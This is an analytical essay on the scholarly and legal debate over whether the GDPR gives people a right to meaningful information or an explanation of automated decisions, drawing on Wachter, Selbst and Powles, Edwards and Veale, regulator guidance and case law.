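# Defences of a GDPR right to meaningful information about automated decisions

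## The GDPR articles and the argument that they contain no right to explanation

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how organisations may collect and use information about people. It has applied in every member state since May 2018. Several of its articles cover decisions that computers make about people with no real human involvement, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Since 2016 lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed about what those articles entitle the refused applicant to know. Some argue that she can require the lender to tell her why the system refused her, while others argue that she can learn only that a system made the decision and, in general terms, how it works. In the GDPR, the applicant is the data subject, the person whose data an organisation processes, and the lender is the controller, the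 organisation that decides why and how to process them.

### What the law provides

The disputed words appear in Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h). Each requires the controller to disclose "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling" (profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). At least for decisions that fall under Article 22(1) and (4), the controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for the data subject.

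The three articles have different triggers. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the data subject herself, and it requires notice at that moment. Article 14 covers data that the controller obtains elsewhere, such as from a credit agency, and it allows up to a month for notice. Article 15, the right of access, applies when the data subject makes a request, which she may do before or after a decision.

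Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract between the data subject and the controller, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or when the data subject has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to protect the data subject's interests with suitable measures, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22(4) restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in any of these decisions.

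None of these paragraphs mentions an explanation. The GDPR expressly mentions one only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered passages before the articles of an EU law, and they guide interpretation but do not themselves create duties. Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recital 63, by contrast, states that the right of access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets and the copyright in software, though the outcome should not be "a refusal to provide all information".

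Article 12(a) of the European Union's Data Protection Directive (1995), which the GDPR replaced, already entitled people to "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing of data concerning" them, at least for automated decisions. The Directive did not require this knowledge to be meaningful, and it did not mention the significance or consequences of the processing. The notification duties in Articles 10 and 11 did not cover the logic, so people could learn about it only by asking. Article 15, on automated decisions, gave only one example of a safeguard, which was an arrangement that let people give their point of view.

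### The claim of 2016

The idea that the GDPR would give people explanations spread largely through a short workshop paper for machine-learning researchers, Goodman and Flaxman's *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016). In it, they said that users would be able to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. The first version based this right on the recitals. It quoted the promise of an explanation of the decision reached "after [algorithmic] assessment", with the bracketed word added by Goodman and Flaxman. It cited the provisions as Article 11 and recital 38, whose counterparts in the adopted GDPR are Article 22 and Recital 71. But the same paper described the recitals as giving the rationale of the law without being law, so the right had no binding source.

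A later version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper dropped the recital and relied on the duty to give meaningful information in Articles 13 and 14. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), presume this was because recitals are not binding, and point out that the revised paper still did not mention the identical words in Article 15. Goodman and Flaxman proposed that an explanation should at least describe how input features relate to predictions. Someone should be able to tell from it whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant, and which features matter most.

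### The no-right position

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, researchers at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, posted the rebuttal online in January 2017. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* argued that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a specific decision after it is made. Within the year, Selbst and Powles replied that the right to meaningful information already amounts to a right to explanation. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale replied that a right to explanation might exist but would be a weak remedy.

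The argument begins by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A system-level explanation describes how a decision system works in general, including its purpose, the data it considers and its decision tree or classification structure. A decision-level explanation gives the reasons for one result about one person. Wachter and colleagues call these explanations of "system functionality" and "specific decisions". They also distinguish explanations given before a decision from those given after it, and illustrate the four combinations with an automated credit score.

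| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The types of data considered, the purpose of the score, its possible effect on an interest rate | The same general account |
| Decision-level | Normally impossible, because there is no decision yet to explain | The applicant's own score, the data behind it and the weight of each item |

They allow one exception to the impossibility. If the model is simple or linear and the controller discloses it in full, an applicant could in principle work out her result in advance. They deny that there is any right to an explanation of an individual decision after it is made, which they take to be the right that the press and other researchers had announced.

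Such a right would fit best in Article 22(3), whose safeguards apply once a decision exists, but that paragraph does not list an explanation among them. Wachter and colleagues concede that Recital 71 would require exactly this explanation if it were binding. But they cite the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Recitals serve to clear up ambiguity, and Wachter and colleagues find none in the minimum safeguards in Article 22(3). They also appeal to the rule of law. A controller that infringes data subjects' rights can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and they argue that it would be highly controversial to impose such a fine for breach of a duty that no article clearly states.

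The drafting history suggests that the omission was deliberate. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. The European Parliament's 2013 amendment would have put one in the binding text, guaranteeing "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The Council, which represents the national governments, preferred to leave the explanation to a recital, and the final text did so. This is strong evidence against reading a right to explanation into Article 22, because the lawmakers had the option of a binding version and did not adopt it. It is much weaker evidence about Articles 13 to 15, which do contain a binding duty to give meaningful information.

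The drafting history also raises some doubt about what Recital 71 promises. In the Parliament's draft, "such assessment" referred to an assessment by a human being. The recital kept the phrase but refers to human "intervention", so it could be read as promising reasons for the reviewer's decision rather than the machine's. Goodman and Flaxman inserted "algorithmic" in brackets, which makes the text refer to the machine's decision. Wachter and colleagues do not discuss this ambiguity and assume that the recital means the automated decision.

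Their main objection to finding a right to explanation in Articles 13 and 14 is timing. A controller has to give the notices these articles require when it collects the data, before any decision, and at that stage only a system-level explanation is possible. They admit that Article 14 complicates this argument, since a notice about data from a third party may arrive up to a month later. Their second objection is that Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) refer to Article 22(1) and (4) but not to Article 22(3), which contains the safeguards, so the text does not connect the notices to a right to contest a decision already made.

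### Article 15 and the national precedents

Timing cannot rule out a decision-level explanation under Article 15, because an applicant can make an access request the day after she is refused. Wachter and colleagues grant that this makes such an explanation plausible at first glance, but they argue that Articles 13, 14 and 15 should be read together. Articles 13 and 14 impose a duty to notify, and Article 15 uses the same words to provide the matching right to ask. If those words mean a system-level explanation in Articles 13 and 14, they argue, they should mean the same in Article 15.

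Several points of language support the inference. "Envisaged" consequences lie in the future. If the phrase applied after a decision, the controller would have to predict how the result will affect the particular person, including how other organisations might use it, which Wachter and colleagues find incoherent. The German version uses "angestrebten Auswirkungen", the effects that the controller intends, which again suggests a description of the system's aims. "Existence" refers only to whether automated decision-making takes place. In Recital 71, where the drafters did have a particular decision in mind, they wrote "explanation of the decision reached", and it would be odd to choose such different words in Article 15 for the same thing.

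Most of this argument concerns the words around "logic involved" rather than the phrase itself, which could refer equally well to the logic a system has followed or the logic it will follow. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the items in Article 15(1)(h) must all refer to the past or all to the future. A reader who sees them as separate items of information has no reason to accept that premise. Wachter and colleagues say that semantics alone cannot make the conclusion certain, which is why they turn to how member states had applied the 1995 Directive.

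Their main precedent is Germany. One section of its data protection act gave people a right to the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision and, under an extended right of access, to the "logical structure" of the processing. If access to the logic had already included the reasons, the legislature would not have needed to grant them separately. German courts had also protected scoring formulas. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a person may learn which data went into her score, but not the formula, the weights, the statistical values or the comparison groups, because these are trade secrets.

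SCHUFA is a weaker authority than it looks. The court held that no automated decision had taken place, because SCHUFA only prepared a score and a human decided on the credit. It therefore declined to say how much of the "logic involved" a controller must reveal. Wachter and colleagues report this, and use the case to show how strongly courts tend to favour trade secrets. In one footnote, they even read the SCHUFA judgments as granting a limited right to an explanation after a decision.

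Austrian practice was even less uniform. The Austrian statute required controllers to explain the logical sequence of an automated decision on request, in generally understandable form. The country's Data Protection Commission usually took this to mean explaining how the system works. In December 2007, however, it stated that the duty would extend to the criteria and their weighting, so that the person could understand how the decision was reached, subject to a case-by-case check for trade secrets. The remark was hypothetical, because the applicant had invoked a different provision, but it shows an authority reading "logic" to cover an individual result. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the Austrian decisions partly contradict one another. The precedents show that a system-level reading was more common before 2018, but not that it was the only one available.

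### What remains on this view

According to Wachter and colleagues, the GDPR grants a limited "right to be informed" that lets people find out that automated decision-making exists and receive a system-level explanation of it, subject to trade secrets. This right applies only to solely automated decisions, so a lender might escape it by having an employee nominally approve each result. The European Parliament tried to close that gap by extending the rule to decisions "predominantly" based on automated processing, but failed. A right based on Article 22(3) would be even narrower, because that paragraph does not cover decisions authorised by EU or national law.

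Wachter and colleagues called the missing right a critical gap and warned that the GDPR might prove toothless. They recommended adding a right to explanation to Article 22(3) and having a trusted third party audit decision systems where trade secrets prevent disclosure. They also thought courts might still find such a right in the existing text. A court might hold that people cannot contest decisions they do not understand, and that Article 22(3) therefore implies a right to explanation. Or it might interpret "logic involved" in Article 15 to cover individual decisions, which they considered "plausible (but unlikely)".

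## Selbst and Powles: meaningful information is a right to explanation

Wachter and colleagues based their reading of Articles 13 to 15 on the timing of the notices and the words around "logic involved". In November 2017, the legal scholars Selbst and Powles objected that Wachter and colleagues had never analysed the word "meaningful". They argued that a controller that must give someone meaningful information about the logic of a decision owes that person an explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not".

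### What makes information meaningful

Selbst and Powles are confident that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training, because Articles 13 to 15 set out her rights. They offer the rest of their reading more cautiously, as an argument about how authorities and courts should interpret the text.

Selbst and Powles base their reading on a functional test, under which information is meaningful if it enables the data subject to do something, such as contest the decision under Article 22(3). They recognise that people also value explanations for their own sake, because nobody wants to be subject to decisions they cannot understand. But people differ in how much explanation they need to feel in control, so it is harder to establish how much a controller owes them on that basis than to establish what they need in order to act. Selbst and Powles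 also fear that a vague interest in autonomy would lose out to concrete interests such as trade secrecy.

At a minimum, the information must let the data subject exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. For example, she should understand an automated decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles find support for this minimum in Article 5, which requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, and in Article 12, which obliges controllers to facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights. Their example sets a high standard because someone who suspects discrimination usually needs to know how the system treats other people, which the reasons for her own result may not reveal.

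Above the minimum, Selbst and Powles leave the form of the explanation open. A rule that every explanation must list the principal factors, for instance, might rule out neural networks that a controller could usefully explain in another way. They also cite translations of "meaningful" to support a flexible, functional reading. The German text uses *aussagekräftige*, roughly "informative", while the French *utiles* and the Dutch *nuttige* both mean "useful". The French and Dutch words support this reading most, since information can be useful only for some purpose. The Court of Justice later compared language versions in a similar way.

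Selbst and Powles do not settle what the phrase "significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing adds. It may refer to a separate item of information about what follows from the result, such as whether the lender grants a loan and at what interest rate. Or it may qualify the words before it, so that the controller has to explain how the logic applies to the particular data subject. The second reading would by itself establish a right to a decision-level explanation, whereas under the first the case for that right depends entirely on the word "meaningful".

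Selbst and Powles use Article 22 only to support their argument and accept that a right to explanation cannot be derived from it. But Article 22(3) introduces its safeguards with "at least", so the list does not exclude an explanation, and the safeguards have the same purpose that Selbst and Powles ascribe to Articles 13 to 15. Selbst and Powles also draw little from the drafting history. The negotiators rejected many proposals and may have left an explanation out of Article 22(3) because Articles 12 to 15 already provided for one.

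### The attack on the no-right position

Selbst and Powles accuse Wachter and colleagues of narrowing the "right to explanation" before refuting it. The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper denies that any such right exists, yet the paper finds a right to system-level explanations in the GDPR and merely calls it a "right to be informed". Selbst and Powles predicted that the defendant in the first case on these provisions would cite the title. Their criticism is fairer to the title than to the paper, whose introduction specifies which right it denies. It also doesn't settle whether an applicant may learn why the lender refused her.

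Selbst and Powles dispute the distinction between system-level and decision-level explanations. A machine-learning system finds patterns in past data and builds a model from them. The finished model is generally deterministic, so the same input produces the same output unless the model changes. Anyone with an applicant's data and a complete explanation of the model can therefore work out the applicant's result. Wachter and colleagues had listed feature weights and "case-specific decision rules" under decision-level explanations. Selbst and Powles reply that there are no case-specific rules, because the same model decides every case.

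If they are right, the timing distinction also fails. A controller that has someone's data and can explain its model can also explain, before it issues any decision, what the model does with those data. The data subject could even do the calculation herself, although Selbst and Powles concede that this would probably require disclosure of the whole model, which trade secrecy might prevent. Wachter and colleagues had allowed this possibility for simple models disclosed in full, and Selbst and Powles treat this exception as the general rule. They add that this leaves no basis for the narrow reading of Article 15 that Wachter and colleagues had carried over from the notices.

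The reply works better for access requests than for notices. A lender might receive an application on Monday, then update its model before obtaining the credit file on Wednesday. The lender could not include the result in Monday's notice, even if its model were deterministic. But an applicant who makes an Article 15 request after a refusal does not have this problem.

Selbst and Powles also argue that the GDPR strengthened the law by adding "meaningful" to the Directive's wording and introducing rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues had written that the GDPR appears to offer less protection than the Directive for explanations, a reading that Selbst and Powles call "unfathomable". They give the German and Austrian precedents little weight because these are two member states' non-binding interpretations of little-used provisions that the GDPR has replaced.

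Finally, they find it inconsistent to dismiss Recital 71 on explanations as non-binding but rely on Recitals 47 and 63 to limit disclosure for the sake of trade secrets. This criticism is only partly fair. A recital may help to interpret a right that an article grants, and Recital 63 does that for the right of access. Article 15(4) also protects the rights of others, at least when someone requests a copy of her data. Selbst and Powles have a stronger argument from the text of Recital 63, which does not allow a controller to refuse all information.

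### An invented credit score

A simple example shows what different disclosures would tell a refused applicant. Suppose a lender accepts everyone who scores at least 50 on this formula:

Score = 50 + 2 × years at address − 15 × missed payments

An applicant with four years at her address and one missed payment scores 50 + 8 − 15 = 43, and the lender refuses her.

If the lender discloses the full formula, the system-level explanation in this case contains the decision-level one, because she can use the formula to reproduce her score of 43. She can see that she would have scored 58 without the missed payment. If the record of that payment is wrong, she has a ground to contest the refusal. If it is right, she can work out that she would need seven and a half years at her address to make up for it. She can also see how the lender treats others. It never refuses anyone with a clean payment record,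 but among people who have missed a payment it favours those who have not moved for a long time. She might ask whether that disadvantages recent immigrants.

The lender might instead tell her only that it considers time at address and missed payments. She could then check both for mistakes, but she would not know which one led to the refusal or whether a correction would change the result. Selbst and Powles say that a list of factors like this permits some error checking but is "not much of an explanation".

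A third possibility is to disclose the average importance of each factor. Suppose applicants have spent an average of ten years at their address, and one in ten has missed a single payment while the rest have missed none. Time at address then adds 20 points to the average score, and missed payments subtract 1.5. The lender could truthfully report that time at address matters far more on average. But this applicant gained 8 points from her address and lost 15 for the missed payment, so she might wrongly conclude that the lender refused her for moving too recently. Selbst and Powles make the same point more generally, saying that average importance explains a good amount to typical people but nothing to outliers.

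### What determinism does not prove

All three disclosures describe the same deterministic system, but only the formula lets the applicant derive her result. Because the system is deterministic, a complete system-level explanation includes the individual decision, but an incomplete one may not. Neither side thinks the GDPR requires a complete explanation.

Selbst and Powles fill this gap with the functional test. Because the right belongs to the individual, average importance is not meaningful information for an applicant whom it does not help. A bare list would suffice only if "meaningful" meant enough information to stop people feeling that they have no control, which Selbst and Powles call an "autonomy placebo". They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on accepting their definition of "meaningful", and they earlier describe the functional test as open to interpretation. Someone who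 thinks "meaningful" means only "intelligible to a layperson" can accept everything they say about determinism and still believe the list is enough.

The invented formula is informative because it is short. A neural network can be just as deterministic, but it may have millions of parameters. An expert could use a printout of them to compute the applicant's result, but neither the expert nor the applicant would learn from it why the result came out that way. Selbst and Powles acknowledge that many machine-learning systems cannot be explained at either level, and their argument concerns only systems for which some explanation is possible.

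They also qualify "deterministic" with "generally" because they cannot exclude systems with randomised outputs. They argue that if a system in effect rolls a die, the individual result needs no explanation beyond that of the system. Such systems are more common now than in 2017, since large language models often choose their words by random sampling. Selbst and Powles also set aside technical feasibility, because controllers cannot lawfully use a technology that cannot provide what the law requires. They do not decide how much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated, but they question the view that a trivial amount is enough, because that would leave the provisions with almost no purpose.

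### The authorities' guidelines and the rejoinder

Both sides could soon cite the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which gave the joint view of the national data protection authorities. The draft appeared in October 2017 and the final version in February 2018. The guidelines are influential but do not bind the courts.

Several passages in the Working Party's guidelines support Selbst and Powles. In the draft, the Working Party asked for information that was "meaningful to the data subject". In the final version, it required information "sufficiently comprehensive for the data subject to understand the reasons for the decision". It said in both versions that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how it was made and on what basis. It also rejected complexity and trade secrets as excuses for refusing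 information. Finally, it held that a decision is still "solely" automated if the human reviewer lacks the authority or competence to change it, so a token check is not enough.

Other passages support the view that there is no right to explanation. The draft says that Article 15 implies "a more general form of oversight", not a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The final version says that Article 15(1)(h) requires information about envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", although the article itself makes no such contrast. It adds that controllers should provide general information about the factors and their "weight" on an aggregate level, which should also be useful for challenging the decision.

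In the invented case, "weight" could refer to the 2 and 15 points in the formula or to average effects. The points would let the applicant discover why the lender refused her, while the averages would lead her to think that her address mattered most. Only the points would help her challenge the refusal, but "aggregate level" fits the averages better, so the guidelines do not settle the dispute.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) came closest to a reply in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In a version revised in 2018, they call the final guidelines "very ambiguous" but argue that they support the view that there is no right to explanation. They also deny that the information must help people contest decisions, which the functional test assumes. Articles 13 to 15 do not state such a requirement, and the legislators did not adopt an earlier draft that would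 have linked the information rights to the whole article on automated decisions. On their view, a controller has to tell people about their rights and remove obstacles to using them, but does not have to give them information to support a challenge.

They offer another account of "meaningful", based on Article 12(7), which allows controllers to add standardised icons to their notices to give "a meaningful overview of the intended processing". They think this wording suggests general information for a mixed audience. This is a serious alternative to the functional test, but it fits notices better than access requests, because Article 12(7) mentions only the notice provisions, Articles 13 and 14.

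In the same paper, Wachter and colleagues make a proposal with a similar aim to the functional test. They want explanations that help people act, and they recommend counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for another result. The invented lender could write that the applicant would have scored 58, and received the loan, if she had missed no payments. That gives her something to check and contest without revealing the formula. Wachter and colleagues think the GDPR does not require even this much. They also admit that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess bias, so this explanation might still fall short of the minimum that Selbst and Powles set for discrimination claims.

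### Other defences of the right

Some scholars defended the right on the basis of other GDPR articles. In a 2017 chapter on automated decisions, Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave argued that the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) implies a duty to give reasons for it. This ties the duty directly to contesting a decision, but the duty can apply only where Article 22(3) does. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, Malgieri and Comandé (2017) read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22. By "legibility" they mean that information should be transparent and comprehensible.

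Moerel and Storm, in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, read the words "at least" in Article 22(3) together with Recital 71. They point out that the Court of Justice forbids using a recital to contradict an article, but that adding an explanation to the article's open list of safeguards does not contradict it. This shows that an explanation may be one of the safeguards, but not that it must be. They also quote the Norwegian data protection authority, whose view is close to the functional test. It held that, whatever the difference between the article and the recital, the controller must explain the decision so that the data subject can understand the result and exercise her rights. Moerel and Storm think both sides overlooked a wider duty under the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires a controller to be able to justify the correlations its system relies on, whether or not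 anyone asks for an explanation.

Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, likewise treats the right as part of a larger system of accountability. She bases it on the safeguards in Article 22, read with Recital 71 and the guidelines, and on the information rights in Articles 13 to 15.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court also combined these provisions, relying on Article 15 "in view of Article 22" to require the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision (Mostowy, 2022). Scholars still disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a general right to an explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) maintained that it does not, but left open whether "logic" might mean more in Article 15 than in Article 13.

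## Edwards and Veale: a possible right, but a weak remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Edwards, a professor of internet law, and Veale, a researcher on machine learning in the public sector, questioned whether a right to explanation would help people. The scholars who argued over whether the GDPR contains such a right had mostly assumed that it would help. Edwards and Veale thought Article 15 might well entitle a refused loan applicant to an explanation, but they doubted that this would remedy most of the algorithmic harms that had made the idea popular.

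### Where a right might lie

Edwards and Veale find little support in Article 22 for a right to an explanation. The safeguards in Article 22(3) matter only where people cannot refuse a solely automated decision, for example because they have already consented. They think it paradoxical that someone who has given up the right to refuse should gain an equally powerful right to an explanation. This is not very paradoxical, since Article 22(3) already gives the same people a right to contest the decision.

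Article 22(4) offers slightly more. It requires "suitable measures" when a decision uses especially sensitive data but does not list any, so a court looking for examples would have to turn to Recital 71, which includes an explanation among them. Even so, Edwards and Veale call these provisions "shaky foundations" for a right meant to apply across the EU. In a follow-up article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they added that member states might interpret the texts differently.

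Edwards and Veale were more hopeful about Article 15. In 2017 they wrote that it seems to promise an explanation of a particular decision, "despite some textual quibbles", because people can make an access request after the decision. One quibble concerns the word "envisaged", which Wachter and colleagues took to refer to the future. Edwards and Veale point out that Recital 63, which describes the same right, mentions the consequences of processing without that word. By 2018 they were more cautious and saw an "unresolved doubt" about whether Article 15 covers anything beyond what a controller can say before it decides.

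They also think Article 15 covers more decisions than Article 22. The controller must give meaningful information "at least" for decisions under Article 22(1) and (4), which are solely automated. They read these decisions as one example, so the duty can also cover decisions that people make with a system's help. This would matter a great deal in practice, because most important decisions involve a human at some point. But "at least" may only set a minimum, which requires the controller to explain solely automated decisions and leaves it free to explain others. The wording doesn't clearly create a wider duty, and Edwards and Veale acknowledge that there was hardly any European case law on the point.

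### Three cases of algorithmic harm

They then apply the law to incidents that had shaped public opinion about algorithms. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, studied the adverts that Google's AdSense delivered for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites. On one site, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to draw an advert suggesting an arrest record. The process was apparently solely automated, but Article 22 also requires a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An advert does not change anyone's legal status, and Sweeney could have ignored it. The harm fell mainly on black people as a group, whereas the GDPR gives rights to individuals.

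Suppose a court nevertheless found that the advert was a significant decision about Sweeney. If Google had used data on race, she could invoke Article 22(4) and perhaps claim an explanation through Recital 71. But the system more probably combined many ordinary signals that together acted as a proxy for race. To find out, she would need to know which inputs mattered, which would require something like the explanation she was trying to claim. Edwards and Veale compare this to a Catch-22. Article 15 helps a little, because a controller must disclose on request whether it makes solely automated decisions about someone, but that would not tell her whether ordinary data had acted as a proxy for race.

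Article 22 does not cover the use of risk scores in American criminal courts, because the scores are at least nominally advisory and the decisions are therefore not solely automated. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that these scores were racially biased. Edwards and Veale also ask whether a model's output, usually a classification or an estimate, is a "decision" at all. The Court of Justice later held that a credit score from SCHUFA can be one if lenders draw strongly on it. Edwards and Veale's broad reading of "at least" would bring advisory scores within Article 15, except in policing, which the GDPR leaves to a separate directive.

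In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González asked Google to remove a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid, and the Court of Justice ruled in his favour. He apparently had no interest in why Google's algorithm ranked the page so highly, and an explanation would not have removed the link.

These examples show that many algorithmic harms fall outside any right to explanation or need a different remedy. They are less relevant to a borrower who has been refused a loan, since that person is clearly the subject of a decision and wants to change it. Edwards and Veale concede that their cases may not be typical and that an explanation may help overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare.

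### Explaining a model and explaining a result

Someone with a right to an explanation still needs one that she can use. Model-centric explanations give everyone the same information about the model as a whole: its designers' intentions, its training data, its accuracy, how it was tested and roughly how it turns inputs into outputs. Subject-centric explanations describe how the model behaves for inputs close to one person's data. They resemble decision-level explanations but do not require a decision, because anyone with access to the model can enter real or invented data. Edwards and Veale therefore agree with Selbst and Powles that such an explanation can come before a decision.

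They list four subject-centric types. The last column below applies each type to a refused loan applicant.

| Type | Question it answers | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based | What changes to my data would have changed the result? | To find out which errors are worth correcting |
| Case-based | Which records in the training data are most like mine? | To argue that the comparison is a poor one |
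| Demographic-based | What are the people who received similar treatment like? | To look for signs of discrimination |
| Performance-based | How confident is the model about me, and how often is it wrong about people like me? | To justify a request for human review |

The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues later recommended belong to the sensitivity-based type. Edwards and Veale believe subject-centric explanations generally help lay people more than model-centric ones. They cite a 1987 experiment in which people completed tasks better with subject-centric explanations, even though both kinds gave the same amount of information. But the participants were carrying out a computer-assisted search, which is a very different task from contesting a decision.

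A diagram in Edwards and Veale's paper shows how much the usefulness of an explanation can vary. It plots applicants by two variables, x and y, with a boundary between those the model accepts and those it refuses. One refused applicant clearly needs a higher x, and raising y would also help. Another sits in an odd pocket of the diagram and could get out by raising or lowering either variable. He will probably wonder why the model has such a pocket at all, and a list of possible changes to his data would not explain that.

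Even correct advice can mislead people when a model's decision boundary is irregular. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a bank suggests that a refused applicant increase her account balance to $14,000. She may assume that any larger balance would also be enough, but a complex model might still refuse her at some higher balances. The paper proposes adding a card with an interpretation of the advice that is valid for the bank's model.

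People with unusual data may get the worst explanations. Edwards and Veale expect many requests to come from people who feel that a system has misjudged them, and think these people are more likely than average to differ from the training data. To make an explanation understandable, developers often approximate the complex model with a simpler one around the person's case. Like a trend line through scattered points, the simpler model can fit typical cases but miss unusual ones, so the explanation may not fit the applicant if her data is unusual. Edwards and Veale admit that nobody had tested whether the people who ask for explanations are the ones for whom the approximations fail. The worry also doesn't apply equally to all four types of explanation. However unusual the applicant is, the lender can check a sensitivity-based explanation by entering the changed data into the original model.

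Approximating a model helps protect trade secrets because the lender can explain a decision without revealing its code or weights. A developer can enter many varied versions of an applicant's data into the model, record the results and fit a simple model to them. Edwards and Veale call this a "pedagogical" explanation, while a "decompositional" one examines the model's own structure. The simple model usually covers only people similar to the applicant, so a competitor could not use it to rebuild the whole system. Researchers have shown that a well-funded attacker can copy a model by querying it repeatedly, but controllers could limit how much they reveal to any one person.

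### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale's main worry would remain even if the technical problems were solved. They call it the transparency fallacy, the mistaken belief that people who receive information also have a remedy, and they compare it to online consent. Consent is meant to let people control their data, but in practice they tick a box beneath a privacy policy that few of them read and none can negotiate, and the company then has permission to proceed. Edwards and Veale fear that explanations will become a similar formality, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them.

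The comparison is imperfect, because consent can give a controller a legal basis for processing data, whereas an explanation does not make an unfair decision lawful. The danger with explanations, as Edwards and Veale warned in 2018, is that enthusiasm for the right might lead people to believe that no further laws or other solutions are needed.

Edwards and Veale also stress that the right puts the burden on the person harmed. She has to discover the problem, request an explanation, understand it and then bring a challenge, in countries where legal aid was limited and class actions were rare at the time. The explanation may also come too late to help her, and it may not reveal discrimination, because most bias is unintentional and may become visible only when someone examines how a system treats all its users.

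### Other tools in the GDPR

Edwards and Veale therefore look for remedies elsewhere in the GDPR. Article 17 lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances, but it was unclear whether this included inferences a system had drawn about them. Removing one person's data from a trained model would hardly change it, because models learn from patterns across many records. To have more effect, a group would have to withdraw their data together, and the controller might then have to pay to retrain the model.

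Article 20, on data portability, lets people take their data to another organisation, perhaps one whose model they prefer. It covers only data they have provided, and the Article 29 Working Party considers that this excludes inferences. Consumers who seldom switch energy suppliers are also unlikely to shop around for algorithms, and a defendant in a criminal court cannot choose another supplier.

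Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply while a system is being built. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk, and they expected this to cover most machine-learning systems. If the controller cannot reduce the risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. This could prevent harm to a group before anyone has to complain. But controllers do not have to publish their assessments, the authorities are short of money and technical staff, and the process may turn into form-filling.

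Under Article 42, outside bodies can certify that controllers comply with the GDPR. Edwards and Veale suggest using certification to check algorithms, or the people who use them, against standards for each sector. But certification is voluntary, and privacy seals have a poor record. Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, so they have little reason to punish them.

In their 2018 article, Edwards and Veale also consider action by representative bodies. Article 80(1) allows a data subject to authorise an organisation to complain, sue and claim compensation for her, but she must first notice that something is wrong. Article 80(2) lets member states allow organisations to act without being asked, which is better suited to harms that affect groups. But states can decline, as the British government did, and an organisation acting on its own initiative cannot claim compensation.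 It would also need access to models and training data, and Edwards and Veale expected courts to be reluctant to order that.

In a 2018 *Jotwell* review, Kaminski praised this survey of the GDPR's wider tools but criticised its "almost offhand dismissal of individualized transparency". She argued that impact assessments and certification also need some transparency, because without public oversight companies might capture the system. Her argument is a good reason to inform regulators, experts and civil society, but it does not show that each data subject needs an explanation. She defended individual explanations on the grounds that they support people's dignity and the legitimacy of decisions. Those benefits do not depend on whether anyone wins a challenge.

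### Evidence from access requests and legal disputes

In 2018 Edwards and Veale wrote that access requests take enormous persistence and work mainly for journalists and insiders. The figures in *Digital Omnibus reality check*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, are consistent with this. Of 121 requests connected with noyb's own cases since 2018, only 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% an incomplete one and almost 30% none. Since noyb takes up disputes, its sample probably overstates the problem. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the process satisfactory at nearly all the major online services it covered, although the amount of data and the clarity of the replies varied widely. Both studies looked at access to personal data in general, and an explanation of a decision is probably harder to obtain.

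A study of Uber tests the claim about groups more directly. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled the replies to access requests from 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, to see how pay changed after Uber began to vary fares and drivers' pay independently in 2023. Uber's average share of the fare was still 25%, as the company maintained, but its median share had risen to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. The drivers were volunteers, and Binns and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as the number of drivers.

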